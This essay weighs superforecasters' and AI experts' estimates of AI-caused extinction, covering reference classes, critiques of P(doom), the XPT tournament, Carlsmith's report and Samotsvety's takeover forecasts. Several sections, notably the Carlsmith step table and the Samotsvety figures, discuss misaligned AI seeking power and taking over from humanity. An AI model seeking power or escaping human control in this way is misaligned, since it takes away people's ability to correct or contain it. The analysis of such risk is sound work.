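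| Past cases | Range of estimates | Weighted average | To reach 0.38% | To reach 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 71 to 1 for | 574 to 1 for |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 11 to 1 against | 1.3 to 1 against |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 19 to 1 against | 2.3 to 1 against |

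Someone who starts from known extinction threats needs strong evidence of danger just to get up to the superforecasters' figure. Someone who starts from the arrival of a more capable species needs fairly strong evidence of safety to get down to it. (The comparison is rough, because the XPT's figures run to 2100 and allow for the possibility that superhuman AI never arrives.)

Choosing the class is only the first of several judgements. A forecaster who chooses inventions must also decide which past ones looked threatening, and Freitas-Groff admits that this is subjective. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a formula that adds one imaginary case to the record and counts it as half an extinction. If n past inventions looked threatening, the estimated chance for the next one is 0.5 / (n + 1). Counting seven such inventions gives 6.25%, while counting eighty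 gives 0.6%.

The estimates for species vary even more. After humans arrived, about 67% of genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals died out. But humans are not the only clever animals, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other apes have driven nothing to extinction. The same fossils give an estimate of 67% for humans alone, 17% when spread over the four living genera of great apes, and 0.9% when spread over all 72 genera of primates.

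The estimate also depends on how the classes are averaged. Freitas-Groff's ordinary weighted average across all the classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is 0.03%. The two averages differ by a factor of more than a hundred, whereas the AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight.

Known threats such as asteroids may give too low an estimate of the extinction risk from an AI that pursues goals, because asteroids don't try to kill anyone and killing every last person by accident is hard. The record of natural threats may also understate their danger, since nobody would be here to study it if one of them had wiped out humanity. On the other hand, the estimate could be too high, because scientists have confirmed that a large enough asteroid could cause human extinction but haven't confirmed that AI could.

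The species comparison is useful because theories about AI should apply to animals too. If almost any intelligent being benefits from gaining resources, then clever animals should tend to take them from others, as humans do. But Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. People also help design AI, whereas no species helped design the one that displaced it.

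### A new species or a normal technology?

Larsen thinks the dispute with the superforecasters is mostly about which base rate to use. The superforecasters argue that new technologies rarely threaten extinction. Larsen replies that superhuman AI is more like a new species than a new technology.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* places AI in a line with electricity, the car and the internet. They think AI is important, but in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species", which is the comparison Larsen wants. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) treats whether AI is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense as the fundamental question.

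In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case on how slowly organisations adopt AI when mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They argue that people this careful will have time to notice and fix problems before AI controls anything vital.

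*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast AI progress, argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions.

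That last objection seems right. Electricity is a sensible precedent for how quickly factories and offices will change, but a poor one for whether people could lose control of AI, because electricity has no goals and can't plan. The species comparison is better suited to questions of control, though it is little help in predicting how fast companies will adopt a product. A forecaster could reasonably use both, for different parts of the problem.

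In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. This makes it hard for a layperson to choose a reference class by listening to either side. Deferring to "the experts" doesn't settle the choice either, since Narayanan and Kapoor are AI experts themselves. Freitas-Groff is more hopeful, because comparing the classes at least reveals which assumptions someone needs for a high or low estimate, even if critics complain that people just trade rival classes back and forth.

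### Radiologists, famine and Covid-19

Generalists can use the novelty argument against the experts. Specialists have often expected their own subject to break from past patterns, and they have often been wrong. If experts on harmless technologies say "this time is different" about as often as experts on dangerous ones, hearing AI experts say it should hardly change anyone's mind.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. According to Prospect, the number of radiologists hired has instead risen by 55% at the hospital group it discusses, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Few people knew more about the technology than Hinton, but he was wrong to infer what hospitals would do with AI from what it could do. A generalist who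 had asked how often a machine replaces a whole profession in five years would probably have done better.

*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares today's warnings about AI with the fears of overpopulation around 1970. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* later backed similar fears with a computer simulation. The forecasts relied on exponential growth, as many forecasts about AI do. But the predicted famine didn't come, because farmers greatly increased their yields.

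Critics chose these cases because the warnings failed, so they can't show how often such warnings fail. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Covid-19, where the warnings came true and millions of people died. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" doubted that the growth would continue, because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. Cowen cited Tetlock's work on superforecasters as a point in the base-raters' favour.

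Cowen was describing a style of thought, so the episode doesn't show that actual superforecasters got Covid wrong. The base-raters' mistake was to choose the wrong reference class, the stability of ordinary life, rather than to use base rates at all. Pandemics had happened before, and anyone who started from the history of contagious new viruses had good reason to worry.

Ehrlich and the growthers both extrapolated exponential growth, but only the growthers were right. The difference was whether something would slow the growth in time. Farmers had years to raise their yields, but a virus that doubles every few days leaves little time to respond. The experts can judge the technical obstacles that might slow AI down, but institutions might slow it too, and Hinton misjudged how they would respond.

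### The case against trusting either number

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments must be able to justify their policies to the public, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is inductive, from the frequency of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the reference classes proposed for AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because none shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

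The second is deductive, from a reliable model. This works for asteroids when combined with past observations. Scientists can work out how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable model exists for AI, whose dangers depend on technological progress and politics.

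That leaves subjective judgement, where the reason to trust a forecaster is a good record. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI extinction are just as far from anything a forecaster has been tested on.

They also argue that no realistic track record is long enough to reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster is slightly wrong about one event in a hundred, and luck on the other questions hides the effect on the score. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score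 and about a trillion with Brier scores.

Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and few of the events are rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough with a logarithmic score, which is demanding but possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust anyone's figures, it should be the superforecasters', because past research found that domain experts do worse. This conflicts with their argument that skill at forecasting elections is no reason to believe someone about aliens or AI. If that argument is right, such skill is no reason to rank superforecasters above AI experts either. The research is also weaker than they suggest, since nobody has directly shown that superforecasters beat experts.

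The spread of estimates within each group is a reason to doubt both. Among the XPT's AI experts, the middle half of estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while another quarter gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the tournament's chart. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Patients would conclude that at least some of them were incompetent.

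Wide disagreement within a group means that belonging to it doesn't guarantee being roughly right, but it doesn't show that every member is wrong or that the true probability is low. The AI Futures Project points out that skilled forecasters have also disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, a risk governments still take seriously.

### What is the number for?

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) asks what people hope to achieve with these probabilities, which AI researchers call "P(doom)". Some predictions are small talk, while others attract attention or build a reputation. Harford suspects that warnings about AI have distracted people from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

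Harford also argues that even an accurate forecast can be useless. A large mainframe maker once forecast world demand for computing power in great detail, but it didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply that power, and much of the demand went to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government could know the correct probability of extinction and still not know which dangers to guard against.

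Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic safety researchers, shares this objection and wishes people would stop trading such numbers. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he suggests that people instead ask each other for the least drastic policy that would prevent extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks combining many hunches produces only another hunch.

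Harford is slightly less critical of FRI's Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which AI programs forecast disasters of several sizes. The programs put the chance that AI kills 10% of humanity by 2050 at under 5%. They also forecast smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, which people can observe and which might help in estimating the risk of larger ones. But it is hard to extrapolate from one to the other. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows that if a trend line drawn through smaller events bends very slightly at the far end, the estimate for the largest can fall by a factor of a thousand or more.

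### Can a government do without one?

The main reply to these critics is that a decision still depends on a probability when people refuse to state one. Karger made this point about officials, and it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor too. Their belief that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast. They recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader asked them why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

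A policy decision can imply a probability of extinction. Suppose a country of 300 million people values each life at $10 million and counts nothing else, and a proposed AI law would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth. If the law costs $30 billion, it is worth passing as long as that probability is above 0.01%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk is lower than that, or as if the law wouldn't work, even if it has never estimated the risk. The law would be worth passing at either XPT median. If it cost $3 trillion, the threshold would be 1%, which lies between the two medians, so the government would have to decide whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts.

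Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic because extinction would be so bad that even a 1% estimate can justify drastic measures, such as halting AI development. They think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must provide the evidence, so they examine why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. Their rule about who must provide evidence is defensible for justifying laws, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk is small. The AI Futures Project objects to treating deep uncertainty as assurance of safety.

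The reply shows that governments can't avoid relying on some probability, but it doesn't show whether they should take it from superforecasters or AI experts. The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the law would reduce the risk, which the XPT medians don't include. A rough range that includes both 0.38% and 3% is enough for a government to decide on cheap measures, but for very expensive ones it needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the novelty of AI is little help in working that out.

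## Whether the superforecasters gave the question enough effort

Forecasting skill is of limited use on a question the forecaster has barely studied. Some critics think the superforecasters in the XPT spent too little time on AI, and that a layperson should therefore trust their 0.38% estimate less than their records on other questions would suggest.

If hasty forecasts are merely unreliable, discounting them doesn't bring a reader much closer to the AI experts. The reader with a hunch of 1% who would normally move halfway to the superforecasters' figure would end at 0.69%. Moving only a quarter of the way, because the forecasts look hasty, gives about 0.85%, still well below the experts' 3%. Much of the individual carelessness also cancels out in a median of 88 people's forecasts, as long as some err upwards and others downwards.

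The critics have a better case if haste made the superforecasters' estimate too low. That is true only if the superforecasters studied the subject less than the experts did and more study tends to raise their estimates. The second claim is plausible, since people who haven't thought about a strange danger usually assume life will go on as before.

### Who did more work?

A much larger share of the experts than of the superforecasters had spent over 200 hours on existential risk in the year before the tournament.

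About 19% of the superforecasters dropped out of the tournament, compared with 51% of the experts. If those rates apply to all 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts stayed to the end. Only about 16 of those experts would have been AI experts, assuming they left at the same rate as the others. Staying to the end doesn't prove that someone thought hard about AI, but the dropout rates make it hard to argue that the superforecasters were the less committed group. Because so many experts left, the superforecasters also had fewer of them to learn from.

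The final medians seem to include people who left early. In the post *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, counts 88 superforecasters and 71 experts of all kinds who answered the question on AI extinction. That is far more experts than would remain if the 51% who dropped out were excluded. So if unfinished work is a reason to discount the superforecasters' median, it is also a reason to discount the experts' median of 3%.

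Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, but AI was only one of their subjects. The organisers' recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, also listed biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, with forecasts covering periods from less than three years to more than thirty. There were 59 questions, and McCluskey recalls that the organisers assigned each person at least 15 and encouraged people to look at more. Someone who spent fifty hours on 15 questions would have had a little over three hours for each, including the time spent reading other people's comments. Several questions concerned AI, so reading for one would have helped with the others, but a superforecaster new to the subject would still have had to learn it quickly.

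### What participants remember

McCluskey thought the discussion lacked focus. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months but produced little after the first couple of weeks, and the summaries that teams wrote for one another added almost nothing. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

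Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. The main exception was a participant who thought nobody knew how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog later objected that Pearl's methods solve only part of the problem, because they mostly start from an assumed causal structure, and getting a machine to discover that structure from raw data remained unsolved. With further study, the participant might have returned to their original view.

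Others described the same problems in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One participant had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and other people's notes seemed hastily written. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant said that by the time superforecasters and experts could talk to each other, people had been working for months and no longer had to post in the forum. They thought fatigue had contributed to the lack of agreement, but less than other causes, including biases on both sides.

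The harshest accounts come from the comments on Alexander's post about the tournament. One participant believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, but didn't think they deserved the title, and said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A member of that group thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw someone forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A third participant disagreed in part, and said the best discussions came in the later stages.

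People with complaints are more likely to write such comments, and nobody can tell how common careless answers were. A few absurd forecasts would barely move the median. Reports that some superforecasters wouldn't look closely at AI are more damaging, because that behaviour could have lowered many forecasts.

### Did discussion raise the estimates?

The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% in the first round, when people forecast alone, to 0.38% after months of reading and argument, which suggests that more study doesn't raise their estimates. The AI experts' median also fell, from 6% to 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) adds that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. The gap between the two groups also remained in a smaller FRI project in which people studied AI risk much more intensively.

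This is good evidence against the idea that the superforecasters only needed to hear the experts' arguments. It is weaker evidence about the effect of careful study, because participants complained about these discussions. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by offering new considerations and partly by clearing up misunderstandings of the questions, but said the overall change was small.

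Discussion did not necessarily improve forecasts either. During the persuasion stages, the AI experts' forecast for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million, close to what the superforecasters expected. By the following year, McCluskey had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single forthcoming Anthropic model.

The change of mind that most surprised McCluskey was on natural risks. Someone suggested that an alien invasion might count as one, and the organisers agreed. McCluskey then worried that aliens within about ten light years might be policing the region and could object to humans colonising other stars, and raised the estimate of extinction from natural causes by 2100 from 0.01% to 2%. Someone can think harder about an unfamiliar danger and raise their estimate 200-fold without making it more reliable.

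Newcomers seem to become more worried when someone presents the case to them in person. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares argued there that advanced AI threatens extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. They asked people how likely extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment is if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%.

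The effect was largest among the people who knew least about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

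This audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped write the study, so we can infer little about superforecasters from its figures. But the study suggests that hearing the case for risk for the first time can raise people's estimates a lot, while further exposure raises them much less. It measured persuasion rather than accuracy, and an equally skilled sceptic might have lowered the newcomers' estimates.

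### Unaware or unconvinced?

A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, who talked with many superforecasters and other professional forecasters on the job, has given the most direct testimony that forecasters don't know the arguments. When asked about their estimates of AI risk, or about when they expected advanced AI, the forecasters often showed almost no awareness of why anyone thought AI might be transformative or dangerous. More surprisingly, they showed no interest in finding out.

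Someone had objected that superforecasters might understand the arguments and reject them. The former employee replied that people who do this can explain what they are rejecting and offer a counterargument, and that these forecasters mostly couldn't. That is a fair test, and a layperson could apply it too. But the account is only one person's memory of informal conversations, that person already thought the forecasters were wrong, and it doesn't say how many of them had taken part in the XPT.

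### What superforecasters said after reading the case

Another group of superforecasters did have to study the arguments. Open Philanthropy, which employed Joseph Carlsmith, agreed to a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc. for superforecasters to review his report on whether AI systems might seek power at humanity's expense. The superforecasters first wrote reviews and made forecasts on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round.

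Carlsmith's report breaks the danger into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. It concerns advanced AIs that can make plans and understand what power would let them do. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares the probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
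| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leads to humanity losing power altogether | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

(Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2% rather than 1%. Medians needn't multiply to the overall median, because different people can be in the middle at each step.)

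The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their first three figures imply a 42% chance that people will be able and eager to build such systems and will find safe ones much harder to make than unsafe ones. Carlsmith's figures imply 21%. The superforecasters' combined figure for the last three steps is about 50 times lower than his. They seem to have accepted much of the argument that AI is hard to control, but expected people to contain the damage.

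That makes it harder to dismiss the superforecasters for not understanding the alignment problem. Whether governments and companies could contain a misbehaving AI is partly a political question, and superforecasters are experienced at forecasting politics. Their critics can reply that containment also depends on how capable the AI is. The former Metaculus employee complained that superforecasters don't understand the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A forecaster who overlooked that possibility would be too optimistic about these later steps.

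Readers have also criticised the written reasoning. One called the answers on the fourth step, high-impact failures, "obviously crazy". Carlsmith said the reviews hadn't changed his views much. He also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last step, which he thought was largely a matter of ethics.

Even so, he lowered his estimate somewhat. He would have become more confident in his own view if the superforecasters had given higher figures than his, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they gave lower ones. He also allowed that skilled forecasters may be best at weighing considerations against each other, a skill that is hard to see in a written review. Poor written arguments are therefore a reason to trust a forecast less, but not to ignore it.

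Comparing the reviewers' 1% with the XPT's 0.38% doesn't show that studying the question more raised superforecasters' estimates, because the 1% includes catastrophes that people would survive and runs only to 2070. A question about the year 2200, which assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, allows a slightly better comparison. The reviewers gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Hadshar reports that in the XPT's closing survey, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction and AI experts gave 7%.

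On that question, superforecasters who had studied a long report on the danger were much closer to the AI experts than to other superforecasters. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since "existential catastrophe" includes more than extinction. Some may come from timing, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. If studying the report explains the rest, it less than doubled the estimate.

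### Do the experts deserve the same discount?

Time spent on AI risk is only useful if it includes time spent on the reasons for doubting it. One XPT participant, who commented on Alexander's post, thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with substantial criticism of their views. McCluskey, who disagreed with the sceptics, also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. A biology expert admitted to simply following everyone else's forecasts on the AI questions. (That person's answers wouldn't have affected the 3%, which comes only from AI experts.)

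In Field's survey, people who knew the safety research less well tended to worry less, but the survey can't show whether the worried experts had heard both sides. Field asked how familiar people were with four ideas from AI safety and four from standard machine learning. He also asked whether they agreed with common objections to the case for AI risk, but not how well they knew the arguments behind those objections.

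Experts may also have had fewer good objections to read. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that no community had worked as hard to find arguments against AI risk as the worried community had to find arguments for it. Another replied that more people might have looked for counterarguments, but only casually, like someone trying to win an argument at work. On either account, even an expert who read everything available would have read more careful work arguing for AI risk than against it.

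People who aren't convinced also tend to stop reading. Suppose 100 people start reading a ten-step argument for AI risk, and at each step a fifth of the remaining readers find it unconvincing and give up. About 11 reach the end, and all of them accept the argument. They can truthfully say that everyone who has studied it in full agrees with it, but the same could be true of a bad argument. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) mentions a less innocent process, in which a group keeps a false belief partly because members can use it to decide whom to exclude.

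Good Judgment's reviewers are useful here because they had agreed to assess Carlsmith's report whether or not they found it convincing. They read a long case for the danger without an equally long case against it, yet put the risk at a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate.

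## Forecasters with strong records who give higher estimates

Few participants in the XPT clearly had both tested forecasting skill and knowledge of AI, so we can't tell from the tournament whether the superforecasters gave low estimates because of their skill or because they were unfamiliar with AI. Forecasters who have a strong record and know the subject could help to separate these explanations. If they give high estimates, forecasting skill alone doesn't explain the superforecasters' 0.38%.

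### Samotsvety

The best-known example is Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Eli Lifland, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin started as a team on the forecasting site INFER, then called Foretell. Samotsvety (2022) reports the answers eleven members gave to questions about AI in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. The third column covers the five members who weren't highly engaged effective altruists before they joined.

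| Probability of... | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| "existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070" | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| "Transformative AI (TAI) by 2100, barring pre-TAI catastrophe" | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |

APS-AI is the kind of advanced AI that Carlsmith's report is about. The word "barring" means forecasters should assume that no catastrophe happens before such AI exists, which makes the figure slightly higher. Without that assumption, a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe, for example, would lower the 25% to 22.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, whereas the XPT reported medians.

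A takeover also need not kill everyone, but this difference in wording could reconcile these figures with the XPT's only if most takeovers left survivors. Only about one takeover in 37 could end in extinction to bring the five members' 14% down to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and about one in five to bring it down to the AI experts' 3%.

Most of the members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which the group discussed section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment hired had studied the same report but gave a much lower estimate, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's question also covered catastrophes in which AI stays under someone's control, though Lifland gave most weight to takeovers. Samotsvety published no reasons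 with its estimates, so a layperson can't compare its reasoning with the superforecasters'.

The group's record is strong. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, its three founders won the 2020 season on INFER with a relative score of −0.912, where lower is better, against −0.062 for the next team. In 2021 they scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the site's own professionals. Eight of the eleven people behind the AI estimates list their results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and their Brier scores there are 21% to 37% lower than the median. Four of the eleven are themselves superforecasters. (The page also reports a fourth place on a betting site, and cheerfully explains that it came from one large bet on the Russian invasion of Ukraine.)

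These scores come from ordinary short-run questions, so, like the superforecasters' scores, they are weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. They do show that a person can be very good at forecasting and still give AI takeover a double-digit probability.

### Lifland, Wildeford and Metaculus

Lifland's individual record is among the best in the group, and in February 2024 Lifland ranked first in INFER's all-time ranking. Lifland had also done some research on making AI systems robust to attack. In 2022, Lifland put the probability of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 35%, but wrote in the comments on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* that further thought could move this estimate anywhere from 10% to 90%. Public lists of such estimates have since put Lifland's at about 35% to 40%.

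Lifland's estimate for extinction is lower. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources and it might care about them slightly. Combined with a 35% chance of takeover, that implies a less than 17.5% chance of extinction by this route.

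By then Lifland was working on AI risk full time. Lifland is a main co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at everything within a few years and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone. Another, Thomas Larsen, argues against deferring to superforecasters on AI. Lifland has the mix of forecasting skill and AI knowledge that a layperson would want, but no longer has the outsider's independence that people value in superforecasters.

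The evidence on Peter Wildeford is weaker. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results listed forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for doing well in his prediction contests: Samotsvety, Metaculus, "possibly" Wildeford and "possibly" Karger. The reader said the first three had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but gave no number for Wildeford.

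Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, hardly belongs on the list, because its community's 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearer to the superforecasters' 2.13% than to the AI experts' 12%. In 2022, one person who read Samotsvety's 25% estimate was puzzled that Metaculus's questions on global catastrophes implied only 2% to 2.5%. Lifland replied that Metaculus rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Someone else pointed out that if the world ends, Metaculus forecasters won't lose points for having been wrong.

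Those are fair reasons to discount Metaculus forecasts on AI, but anyone who accepts them can't also cite the same forecasts as evidence that skilled forecasters take the risk seriously.

### Are they a fair sample?

The reader who drew up that list admitted that it was short, that community ties confounded it, and that these forecasters were easier to notice because of their high estimates of AI risk. Lifland is also one of the eleven people behind Samotsvety's figure, so the two aren't independent evidence.

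Chance doesn't explain Samotsvety's estimates. The lowest figure in its published range for takeover is 3%, while a quarter of the XPT's superforecasters gave 1% or more for extinction. If Samotsvety had picked eleven people at random from a large pool like that, the probability that all of them would give at least 1% would be about one in four million. Part of the difference must come from asking about takeover instead of extinction. The rest could come from the members' greater knowledge of AI, their months of talking to one another, or how they joined the group.

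Samotsvety says it recruited some members through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. But the founders don't seem to have picked people for being worried about AI, since Lifland expected a lot of scepticism when the group discussed Carlsmith's report and was surprised to find so little.

The estimates from the five members who weren't already committed to effective altruism are the most informative. These members thought transformative AI slightly more likely than the whole group did, but gave a little over half the group's probability of takeover. So the members with closer ties to the movement were more pessimistic mainly because they expected worse outcomes once such AI existed. The five still put the probability of takeover at 14%, but their answers aren't independent, because they had spent weeks discussing the subject with more worried colleagues and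 several had become more involved in the movement since joining.

Lifland would give Samotsvety's estimates more weight than a combined forecast from superforecasters, but admits to being biased. In the comments, Lifland cited as evidence Samotsvety's results on INFER and two superforecaster predictions, one about Covid cases, that had looked wrong when they were made. A reader objected that anyone can find a few bad predictions by an elite group after the fact, and asked for a comparison on questions chosen in advance, which Lifland agreed would be better. A superforecaster in the discussion conceded that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could and have little incentive to study every question deeply.

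For a fair sample, researchers could list, say, the 200 most accurate forecasters over several years on several sites before learning what any of them thought about AI, and then try to get an answer from every one. Each person would work alone, before any discussion, and use the XPT's wording to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers would also test everyone's knowledge of AI and ask about ties to effective altruism, to see whether accurate forecasters who know more about AI give higher estimates even when they have no such ties.

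The XPT comes closest to this so far, because its organisers recruited superforecasters for their scores. Its participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. That correlation is a better guide than the estimates of a few famous forecasters, and it suggests that being good at short-run forecasting doesn't push people towards either high or low estimates.

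### AI programs with forecasting records

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters by their accuracy on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first program to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction sites, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

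The institute tested whether the remaining overall gap could be due to chance. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

Language models matched superforecasters' accuracy slightly earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and the institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, sooner than the median expert, who said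 2030.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters made mostly alone rather than in their usual teams, and with little chance to update. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to account for the two-year gap, and says this method becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

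Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters compete against bots in the same season. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by only 1.25 in spring 2026. On 1 December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot. Good Judgment's complaint about the 2024 baseline is sound, but the Metaculus result makes it hard to argue that the best bots are still far behind.

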